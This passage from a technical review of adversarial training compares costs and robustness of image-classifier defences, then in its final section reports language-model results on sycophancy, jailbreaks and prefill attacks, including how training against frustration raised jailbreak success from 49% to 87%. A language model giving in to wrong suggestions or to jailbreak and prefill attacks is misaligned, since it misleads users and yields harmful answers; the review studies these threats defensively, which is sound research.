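Suppose $X$ contains 1,000 images, the optimiser takes 1,000 steps on each, and one trip through $X$ is enough. The TUP then takes at most 1 million attack passes, counting one image at a time. It would take fewer if earlier pushes had already moved some images into the target class. Ten target classes would take up to 10 million passes.

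Wang and colleagues set aside 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, trained on the other 45,000, and retrained for 50 epochs. Each method therefore needs $45{,}000 \times 50 = 2.25$ million passes to update the weights of one network. Generating the attacks takes another 2.25 million passes for FGSM training and another 15.75 million for seven-step PGD.

| Training method | Attack passes (millions) | Weight passes (millions) | Total (millions) |
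|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.25 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| PGD (seven steps) | 15.75 | 2.25 | 18 |
| Region, one class | up to 1 | 2.25 | up to 3.25 |
| Region, ten classes in one network | up to 10 | 2.25 | up to 12.25 |
| Region, ten separate networks | up to 10 | 22.5 | up to 32.5 |

On these assumptions, region adversarial training takes less computation than FGSM training to protect one class. Protecting all ten takes nearly three times as much as FGSM training, even if one network could learn from all ten TUPs, which Wang and colleagues did not try. The totals also leave out training the original network, which the method needs before it can compute a TUP.

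Two of the assumptions keep the estimate low. In most experiments, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 images rather than the assumed 1,000, which would raise the total to as many as 10 million attack passes per class. Their charts suggest that 1,000 might be enough, because accuracy after retraining changed little with the size of $X$. The Carlini-Wagner attack also searches for a good value of its constant $c$, and trying five values at 1,000 steps each would multiply the number of attack passes by five.

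Pass counts also understate how long the method takes, because a GPU is most efficient when it processes many images together. FGSM and PGD training can attack a whole batch at once. With 128 images per batch, the 15.75 million attack passes of PGD training become about 123,000 batch operations. Algorithm 1 has to process its images one at a time, because each push depends on the perturbation built up so far. The million passes for one TUP would therefore remain a million separate operations. Each would be quicker than a batch operation, but probably not 128 times quicker on a network as small as LeNet. Computing one TUP could take longer than all the attacks in PGD training.

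Shafahi and colleagues compared two ways of computing untargeted universal perturbations for two ImageNet networks, using the same 5,000 images and ten passes through them. The image-by-image algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, on which Algorithm 1 is based, took 9,856 seconds on one network and 6,076 on the other. Following the average gradient over batches took 482 and 953 seconds and produced stronger attacks, which cut accuracy to 19.8% and 22.5%, compared with 40.7% and 36.0% for the image-by-image algorithm.

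The faster method needs 50,000 image passes for this, about 2% of the attack passes in the FGSM example. A TUP computed the same way would add very little computation to retraining, so the slow solver is a fixable flaw.

### A shared perturbation as a starting point

*Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Pan, Li and Yao, 2024) presents a way to use a shared perturbation while keeping separate ones. It starts from FGSM-PGI, which stores a perturbation for every training image and begins the next epoch's FGSM step from it. Training usually crops and flips images at random, so an image varies slightly each time. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect on these altered copies. The stored perturbations worked about equally well on the copies and the original, so each was in effect universal for one image and its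 variants.

If a perturbation can serve many variants of one image, it may also serve many images. Their method, FGSM-UAP, adds a shared perturbation $\delta$ to each image and computes the gradient there. It then takes one FGSM step using that image's own gradient and trains on the result. The same gradient also updates the shared perturbation:

$$m \leftarrow \mu m + \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(m)\big)$$

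Here $m$ is a running total of gradient signs, and $\mu$, set to 0.3, reduces the weight of older ones. Training also penalizes the network for giving different outputs for the starting point and the finished example, so some of the method's success may come from this penalty.

The simplest of the three variants keeps one perturbation for all images, and another keeps one for each true class. The third keeps a larger collection (50 for CIFAR-10), and a small extra network picks one based on the image's features. All three need far less memory than storing a perturbation for every image.

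FGSM-UAP still computes a separate perturbation for each training image. It uses the shared perturbation only as the starting point for each image's gradient step, so good results for FGSM-UAP are not evidence that one perturbation can replace separate ones for each image.

### Twenty methods on equal terms

Comparisons of training methods often also vary the network, the length of training or the use of extra data, so the effect of the method itself is unclear. Pan and Yao built the FastAT Benchmark to isolate that effect. They reimplemented over twenty methods and trained each for 100 epochs. For each dataset, they used the same 18-layer network for every method and no outside images. They ran each method three times and measured AutoAttack accuracy, training time and memory.

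The table shows average AutoAttack accuracy and training time in seconds. "Stronger noise" is the method de Jorge and colleagues used to prevent collapse. LIET is a one-step method that removes label information during training. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small photographs.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | Time | CIFAR-100 | Time | Tiny ImageNet | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 1,996 | 16.62% | 2,072 | 14.87% | 8,109 |
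| FGSM, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 2,066 | 16.33% | 8,129 |
| FGSM, stronger noise | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 2,063 | 18.79% | 8,163 |
| FGSM-UAP, one perturbation | 49.44% | 2,552 | 25.84% | 2,663 | 18.90% | 10,994 |
| FGSM-UAP, one per class | 49.55% | 2,706 | 25.85% | 2,865 | 19.19% | 12,099 |
| FGSM-UAP, chosen by features | 49.73% | 2,928 | 25.95% | 3,009 | 19.10% | 13,112 |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 2,344 | 19.88% | 11,463 |
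| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 7,015 | 19.77% | 28,573 |

Stronger noise adds over 10 points of accuracy to plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 without adding training time. Switching from there to the simplest form of FGSM-UAP adds 1.7 points and takes another 611 seconds. Switching from FGSM-UAP to PGD adds 1.1 points and takes another 4,475 seconds, so the gain per extra second is less than a tenth as large. On Tiny ImageNet, LIET slightly outperforms PGD in 40% of the training time.

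Averaging the weights over the course of training also adds robustness for little extra time. On CIFAR-10, it raised the score of PGD training by 6 points, from 44.33%, and added about a minute. Pan and Yao's one-step methods also use averaging, so the fair comparison is with the averaged version of PGD. A reader who compared LIET with plain PGD would wrongly conclude that one-step training beats multi-step training by nearly 6 points.

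Giving each class its own perturbation hardly helps. It raised FGSM-UAP's accuracy by 0.11 points on CIFAR-10, 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and 0.29 on Tiny ImageNet, and made training take 6% to 10% longer. The first two gains are smaller than the variation between runs. The results don't support the idea that patterns specific to an image's true class hold a lot of extra information for training.

FGSM-UAP isn't always the most efficient one-step method. On CIFAR-100, FGSM-RS-CS, which is designed to make training converge more smoothly, scored 26.20% in 1,878 seconds, beating all three FGSM-UAP variants in less time. One-step training can also be slower than PGD, as with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's gradient-alignment penalty, which took 35,944 seconds on Tiny ImageNet and scored 17.87%.

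Average training times don't show how much time is lost to failed runs. FGSM training with a random start had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across its three CIFAR-10 runs, compared with 0.15 for LIET and for PGD with weight averaging. Zhao and colleagues stress that one-step methods remain prone to catastrophic overfitting. A developer who has to repeat a collapsed run loses much of the time these methods save.

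Pan and Yao helped develop both FGSM-UAP and LIET, so they had an interest in the outcome, but they have published their code, and PGD still comes first on two of the three datasets. The benchmark does not include region adversarial training or the universal training of Shafahi and colleagues. Adding them would be the simplest way to find out how much robustness they offer for the computation they require.

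### Spending less on easy images

Training can also save time by concentrating its attacks on images near the decision boundary. *Boosting adversarial training in safety-critical systems through boundary data selection* (Jia, Poskitt and colleagues, 2023) proposes RAST-AT, which attacks every image once with FGSM and keeps only those whose predicted label changes. A larger FGSM step selects more images. RAST-AT then trains on the selected images and their adversarial versions.

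Their first test measured accuracy on ordinary test images. The table shows the savings on CIFAR-10 compared with using all the data.

| FGSM step (pixels from 0 to 1) | Data saved | Training time saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 94% | 94% | 15% |
| 0.002 | 89% | 89% | 9% |
| 0.005 | 67% | 69% | 4% |
| 0.01 | 48% | 55% | 3% |

On MNIST, a step of 0.1 cut training time by 85% with no measured loss. MNIST digits are much harder to push into another class, so small steps selected almost no examples, and a step of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 25%.

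The time savings were smaller in adversarial training. RAST-AT took 68.5 seconds, compared with 86.5 for FGSM training with a random start and 149.0 for PGD training. It scored 75% on PGD examples, compared with 74% for FGSM training and 56% for PGD training. That ranking is suspicious, since PGD training usually does best under PGD. Jia and colleagues generated the test examples by attacking the original network, so the scores measure resistance to transferred examples. The timings are still informative, but the experiment does not show that RAST-AT preserves white-box robustness.

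In their experiments, which images counted as "near the boundary" also depended on the selection method. They used three methods to select about 2,000 images each. The two methods based on the network's uncertainty had 1,757 images in common, but RAST-AT shared only about 700 with either. The network can be uncertain about an image's label without FGSM being able to flip it easily, and vice versa.

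*BulletTrain* (Hua, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps every image but varies the number of attack steps. It divides images into those the network already gets wrong, vulnerable ones it gets right until they are attacked, and those that withstand the attack. On MNIST, full seven-step PGD training reached 90.6% robust accuracy. Without attacks on the vulnerable images, accuracy stayed below 40%. Without attacks on the images that withstand them, it still reached 89.2%, and leaving out attacks on misclassified images did no harm.

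Running a full attack to sort the images would defeat the purpose, so BulletTrain guesses from the network's confidence on the clean image. It uses recent robust accuracy to estimate how many images in the batch are safe. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, it gave vulnerable images ten steps, safe images two and misclassified images none. On average, 28% of images counted as vulnerable and 54% as safe. Including the pass that updates the weights, the expected speed-up over ten steps for everyone is

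$$\frac{10+1}{0.28\times 10 + 0.54\times 2 + 0.18\times 0 + 1} \approx 2.3$$

Hua and colleagues applied the method to TRADES and tested the resulting models with white-box PGD. The measured speed-up was 2.2 times, which would cut a 45-hour training run to about 20 hours.

| Training method | Clean images | 20-step PGD | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, ten steps for all | 84.9% | 56.6% | 1 |
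| BulletTrain, two steps for safe images | 85.9% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| BulletTrain, no steps for safe images | 87.5% | 52.1% | 2.7 |

The two attack steps on safe images are worth keeping, because dropping them saves only a little more time and lowers robust accuracy by over 4 points. GAIRAT had problems because it gave almost no weight to images that looked safe. BulletTrain avoids most of that risk by still attacking those images briefly.

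Giving vulnerable images more attack steps also works better than cutting every attack short. At a measured 3.0-times speed-up, TRADES with two steps for every image scored 50.6%. BulletTrain reached 55.9% at the same speed by giving vulnerable images three steps and safe ones two. Under 100-step PGD with ten restarts, the version with ten steps for vulnerable images scored 54.32%, compared with 54.33% for full TRADES. Hua and colleagues did not report results under AutoAttack, the test that revealed GAIRAT's weakness.

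Selection can also increase the computation needed for training. In *Batch-in-Batch*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) make several copies of each image, start each from a different perturbation, attack them all and then choose which to train on. One of their rules keeps the misclassified copy closest to the original image, much like friendly adversarial training. With the stronger-noise form of FGSM, they report a gain of over 13% in adversarial accuracy on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Four copies need four times as many attack passes, but the GPU can process them together, so the time may rise less than fourfold.

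## Does robustness carry over to other norms and other kinds of attack?

A network trained against small pixel changes keeps much of its accuracy under random image corruptions and weak L2 attacks. It loses far more accuracy when the attacker is allowed larger changes, concentrates the change on a few pixels, or shifts parts of the image sideways. These attacks can produce images outside the limits used in training, so even perfect robustness within those limits would not guarantee robustness to them.

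### Larger and smaller budgets

*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (Hou and Liu, 2026) trained CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at several L-infinity budgets and tested each network at all of them. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, with budgets in units of 1/255. The last row is for the paper's own method.

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 1 | Attack at 2 | Attack at 4 | Attack at 8 |
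|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.1% | 83.7% | 71.3% | 41.1% | 7.1% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 82.9% | 75.0% | 51.7% | 18.0% |
| 4 | 88.5% | 80.6% | 74.2% | 56.1% | 26.8% |
| 8 | 84.1% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 57.0% | 31.3% |
| Conditional network | 93.9% | 84.3% | 73.9% | 54.7% | 25.3% |

Training at a budget of 1 gives little protection against attacks at a budget of 8. Training at 8 protects against smaller budgets, but it lowers clean accuracy so much that the network scores below the others at budgets of 1 and 2.

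Accuracy also falls quickly above the common budget of 8. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022), a PGD-trained network's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.5% at its training budget of 8 to 28.1% at 12.

Hou and Liu's conditional network takes the expected attack budget as an extra input and rescales its internal features to suit. Under PGD, it matches or beats the best specialised network at every budget, as Hou and Liu conclude, but under AutoAttack it leads only at a budget of 1 and trails by 6 points at 8. The scores also depend on the defender knowing the attacker's budget and entering it correctly. Hou and Liu tested some budgets absent from training, such as 5 and 7, but these lie below the largest training budget, so they are a much easier test than 12 would be.

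### L1 and L2 attacks

Whether an L-infinity-trained network can withstand an L2 attack depends on the attack's budget. On CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by about 2.3 out of 255 each, well within an L-infinity budget of 8 out of 255. But the attacker can also use the whole L2 budget to change a single value by half its range, which far exceeds that L-infinity budget.

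An L1 budget limits the sum of all the changes, so it favours concentrated attacks even more. *S2O* (2026), which adds a penalty on the network's weights to adversarial training, tests with an L1 budget of 12. An attack can use that budget to change every value by only 1 out of 255, or to turn four black pixels white.

In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) compared many training methods at an L-infinity budget of 8 and an L2 budget of 0.5. They are a different group from the one that developed region adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 for five of the methods, all using the same small network. The last column gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with random blur, noise, weather effects and similar corruptions, here at their highest severity.

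| Training method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity only | 84.3% | 44.4% | 57.0% | 75.2% |
| Friendly, L-infinity only | 87.7% | 43.1% | 55.8% | 75.9% |
| Both norms, average loss | 85.6% | 39.5% | 61.3% | 74.0% |
| Both norms, MSD | 82.9% | 46.1% | 59.0% | 45.8% |
| Both norms, Generalist | 86.9% | 46.2% | 65.1% | 76.4% |

The L-infinity-trained network in the first row does better under the L2 attack than under the attack it trained on. But an L2 budget of 0.5 is small, so this result doesn't show that robustness carries over to L2 attacks in general. Dai and colleagues used an L2 budget of 1 and counted only images that also withstood the L-infinity attack at 8. Their L-infinity-trained network classified 47.5% of images correctly under the L-infinity attack alone and 24.9% when it had to withstand both. The L2 attack with twice the budget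 therefore succeeded on nearly half the images that had withstood the L-infinity attack.

Tests on published models also show that measuring robustness under a single norm overstates it. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Accuracy was 12.3 points lower when averaged over several norms than under L-infinity alone, and 23.5 points lower under each model's worst norm. For models trained against L-infinity attacks, the worst norm was consistently L1.

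### Training on several norms at once

One remedy is to train on more than one norm, but the objectives can conflict. In the table above, averaging the losses from L-infinity and L2 attacks gained 4 points under L2 but lost 5 under L-infinity.

Generalist avoids that loss. It trains one copy of the network against each norm and keeps a running average of their weights. Later in training, it restarts both copies from that average every few epochs. The result beats ordinary PGD training in every column, including clean accuracy. Some of this gain may come from the averaging, which also helped plain PGD training in Pan and Yao's benchmark. A fair comparison would use a running average for each of the other methods too.

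Summary scores also need care, because papers define union accuracy differently. Most define it as the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every attack tested. *S2O* points out that this can never exceed the accuracy under the worst attack. Wang, Mo and colleagues instead use "union" for the average of the L-infinity and L2 scores, which gives Generalist 55.7%. Generalist could score at most 46.2% under the usual definition.

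*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several specialised networks and chooses between them for each input. It reports accuracy under the strict version, in which the attacker may choose among L1, L2 and L-infinity. Its accuracy was 18.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.9% and 15.2% for two earlier methods. On a hundred ImageNet classes it was 39.7%, compared with 37.5% and 35.8%. Even methods designed for several norms therefore fail on most images under this measure.

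### Spatial changes, colours and weather

The PGD-trained network in the first table of *Generalist++* results lost only 9 points on corrupted images, even though corruptions seem to fall well outside a small pixel budget. But these corruptions were random, and an attacker who can tune one, such as fog, to fool the network has a much better chance of succeeding.

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built tests of this harder kind. They optimised fog, snow, JPEG compression, elastic warping and a striped noise pattern to cause errors, and added an L1 attack. Random versions of the new attacks did little harm to classifiers, but the optimised versions caused confident mistakes. The table shows their results for networks trained against L-infinity attacks on a hundred ImageNet classes. Each score compares a network's accuracy under an attack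 with that of networks trained against that attack, so 100 means the two are roughly equal.

| Training budget (out of 255) | L-infinity score | Average score on six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

As the L-infinity training budget increases to 4, the scores against L-infinity attacks and very different attacks both rise, so some robustness carries over. Beyond 8, increasing the budget makes the network worse against the other attacks. A developer who tested only L-infinity robustness would choose a budget of 16 and miss this decline.

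L2 training carried over better, with a best average of 50.7. Kang and colleagues also trained on L-infinity and L2 attacks together, using a rule that Tramèr and Boneh proposed in 2019. For each image, the network learns from whichever attack raises its loss more. This took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. AugMix, which mixes random alterations of each training image, raised an ordinary network's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without any adversarial training.

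Spatial attacks, which move pixels by small distances, can be even harder to withstand. The next table gives Dai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity training and for perceptual adversarial training, which Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi introduced. Perceptual training replaces the limit on pixel changes with a limit on changes in another neural network's internal representation of the image, which matches human judgements of similarity more closely. The "variation penalty" is Dai and colleagues' own addition.

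| Training method | Clean | L-infinity at 8 | Spatial | Recolouring | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 82.8% | 47.5% | 4.4% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| The same, with variation penalty | 72.9% | 48.8% | 18.6% | 48.8% | 12.6% |
| Perceptual | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |
| The same, with variation penalty | 72.5% | 29.4% | 61.8% | 70.7% | 28.8% |

In the first two rows, the spatial and recolouring columns count only images that also withstand the L-infinity attack. Recolouring caused no further errors on these images. The spatial attack caused errors on about nine in ten of them without the penalty and about six in ten with it. This rate depends on the data, and on ImageNette, an easy ten-class part of ImageNet, it was only about three in ten even without the penalty.

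Perceptual training is much better against the spatial attack and much worse against the L-infinity one. The comparison is rough because the networks differ in size and the last column includes a larger L-infinity budget (12) for the first two rows. Dai and colleagues object to calling this protection against unseen attacks. The perceptual budget already contains much of what the other attacks can do, so the network has in effect trained on a bigger set of perturbations. The version without the penalty scored only 9.8% against a strong perceptual attack that used half the training budget.

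### A bound for unforeseen attacks

Dai and colleagues call an attack "unforeseen" only if the set of perturbations it allows, $T$, strictly contains the set used in training, $S$. A new algorithm that stays within the training budget therefore does not count. They then ask how much higher the loss can be under $T$ than under $S$.

Their answer uses the network's features, the numbers $h(x)$ that it computes from an image before the final classification step. The variation of those features over a set of allowed images $N(x)$ is the largest distance between any two of them, averaged over the data:

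$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{u,\,v\,\in\,N(x)} \lVert h(u)-h(v)\rVert\Big]$$

Let $L_S$ and $L_T$ be the average worst-case losses under the two sets. Then

$$L_T - L_S \ \le\ \rho\,\sigma\, V(h,T)$$

Here $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can change with the network's output, and $\sigma$ limits how fast the output can change with the features, so an attacker who can barely move the features can barely raise the loss.

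The two-feature classifier with score $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$ illustrates the bound. Suppose the score is the only feature, so $\sigma=1$, and the loss is logistic, so $\rho=1$. With a budget of 0.1, an attacker can move the score by 0.5 in either direction, so the variation is 1.0. With a budget of 0.2, the variation is 2.0, and under the bound the loss can be up to 2.0 higher than at a budget of 0.1. For the input with a clean score of 0.3, the worst loss rises only from 0.80 to 1.10. The bound holds but is nearly seven times the actual increase, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it can be loose.

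A defender who doesn't know $T$ can't measure $V(h,T)$, so the bound is useful only if we also assume that a small variation over the training set implies a small variation over the larger set. This holds in the example because doubling the budget always doubles the variation. Dai and colleagues prove a similar rule for linear features and any pair of norms, provided that the features don't respond vastly more strongly to some of the directions they use than to others. For deep networks, they have measurements but no proof. Across 315 saved versions of adversarially trained networks for each training norm, the variation over a larger L-infinity or L2 set always stayed below a fixed multiple of the variation over the training set. These measurements did not include spatial attacks.

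The assumption fails when the training set is too small. If $S$ contains only the clean image, its variation is zero for every network, however fragile. Adding a single shared perturbation leaves nearly the same problem. Suppose $S$ also contains the image with $r_t$ added, and $r_t$ changes only $x_1$. A classifier with weights $(0, 4)$ has zero variation over $S$ because its output doesn't depend on $x_1$. Its variation over an L-infinity budget of 0.1 is 0.8, and this grows without limit as the second weight increases. The bound therefore gives region adversarial training no guarantee against a full L-infinity budget or against attacks in other norms.

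The variation penalty in the table comes from this theory and adds the variation over the training set to the loss. For the L-infinity-trained network, it raised accuracy under all attacks together from 2.5% to 12.6%, but it lowered clean accuracy by 10 points and did not help against L2 attacks (24.4% with the penalty, 24.9% without).

### Learning from the attacker

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, instead assume that the learner knows nothing about the allowed changes in advance but can consult an attacker during training. Given a classifier and an example, the attacker either returns a change that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists.

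Their simplest algorithm goes through the training examples one at a time. Whenever the attacker finds an error, the learner adds the altered example, with its correct label, to a collection and updates the classifier. The algorithm stops after a full pass in which no attack succeeds.

How long this takes depends on the Littlestone dimension of the type of classifier, which is the largest number of mistakes that the best possible learner can be forced to make when examples arrive one by one. Suppose a classifier is a cut-off on a line with 1,024 possible positions, and one of those positions classifies every altered input correctly. A learner who always picks the middle of the remaining positions rules out at least half of them with each mistake, so it finds a cut-off that works after at most ten successful attacks, whatever changes the attacker can make.

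If the cut-off can be any real number, the learner may never finish, because there is always another position between any two. Montasser and colleagues prove that learning with such an attacker is possible for every perturbation set exactly when the Littlestone dimension is finite. They also prove that the number of questions the learner must ask the attacker grows with that dimension, though their general lower bound on that number grows extremely slowly.

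The ten-attack guarantee rests on two demanding assumptions. Some classifier of the chosen type must be right on every altered input, and the attacker used in training must never miss an error, though PGD misses some. Montasser and colleagues also give a guarantee for imperfect attackers, but it covers only future attacks by the same attacker, provided that attacker doesn't adapt. They say their methods may not be easy to implement yet.

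Still, PGD training resembles the theory's algorithm in that it keeps attacking the current network. But region adversarial training, as Wang, Chen and colleagues ran it, computed its perturbation from the original network and did not run an attack again.

### Methods that focus on the boundary or share a perturbation

Friendly adversarial training is a boundary-focused method with results on both L2 attacks and corruptions. In the small CIFAR-10 network, it scored about 1 point lower than PGD training under L2 and 1 point higher on corruptions. Its clean accuracy was 3 points higher, so its accuracy fell further under corruptions than that of PGD training. On CIFAR-100, Wang, Mo and colleagues report a clearer gain on corruptions, 45.5% compared with 41.4%. Their L2 results are mixed, with friendly training ahead by 4 points in the small network and behind by 2 in a larger one. These results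 do not support the idea that staying near the boundary gives broader protection.

There is less evidence about methods based on shared perturbations. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested region adversarial training, and Shafahi and colleagues tested universal training. Both groups used only attacks that alter pixel values directly, so their results do not show how networks trained with these methods would respond to a spatial attack or optimised fog.

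Training on a shared perturbation might help more against weather than against attacks that weaken an object's own features, because a shared perturbation adds strong patterns to an image, as snow and fog do. But Kang and colleagues found that large training budgets reduced robustness to other attacks, and the TUPs for CIFAR-10 had a limit of about 25 out of 255. Running the region-trained networks on CIFAR-10-C would be an easy first test.

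### Language models

Mismatched training also weakens text classifiers. Hou and Liu trained versions of a news classifier against word substitutions of different strengths. Under the strongest attack, the version trained on mild substitutions scored 7.0%, slightly below the 7.9% scored without adversarial training. The version trained on the strongest substitutions scored 23.3%.

Latent adversarial training perturbs a chat model's internal activations, the numbers passed between its layers, and trains the model to behave safely anyway. Refusal-feature adversarial training does this with a single direction associated with refusing harmful requests, which makes it the closest counterpart to training on a shared perturbation.

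Consistency training has a related aim: teaching a model to treat a manipulated prompt as it would the plain version. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) compared methods that match the model's outputs with methods that match its activations, and tested whether training against one threat helped with others. The table shows their results for Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google. Lower is better in every column.

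| Trained against | What training matched | Sycophancy | Jailbreaks | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | Activations | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | Outputs | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Frustration | Outputs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Sycophancy means giving in to a user's wrong suggestion, and its score is relative to the untrained model. The jailbreak column shows the share of attacks that got a harmful answer. The frustration score, from 0 to 10, rates signs of distress after repeated rejection. In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and the score is the resulting increase in compliance.

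Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy and cut frustration by over four-fifths, but it did not reduce jailbreaks, so it seems to have taught the model something other than resistance to them. Training against frustration raised the jailbreak success rate from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is appropriate with an impatient user but not when a request is dangerous.

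The same training lowered the prefill score, but that score is the model's compliance under attack minus its compliance without the attack. The score can therefore fall because the model complies more often without the attack, without the model refusing more often under attack.

This conflict doesn't arise in image classification, because the right response to every attack is to keep the original label. The negative transfer between language-model threats is therefore weak evidence about image attacks. The experiment also used only one base model, and it can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the threat, because the rows differ in both.

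In another experiment, on a smaller Gemma model, the three activation-based methods shifted the model's internal state in similar directions. Copying one mid-layer activation from a trained model into the original recovered 78% of the accuracy gain on questions where the original had followed a wrong suggestion. Much of the protection against sycophancy was therefore concentrated in that activation. In the larger model, activation-based training against sycophancy also helped against prefill attacks, but it had almost no effect on jailbreaks and made frustration worse.
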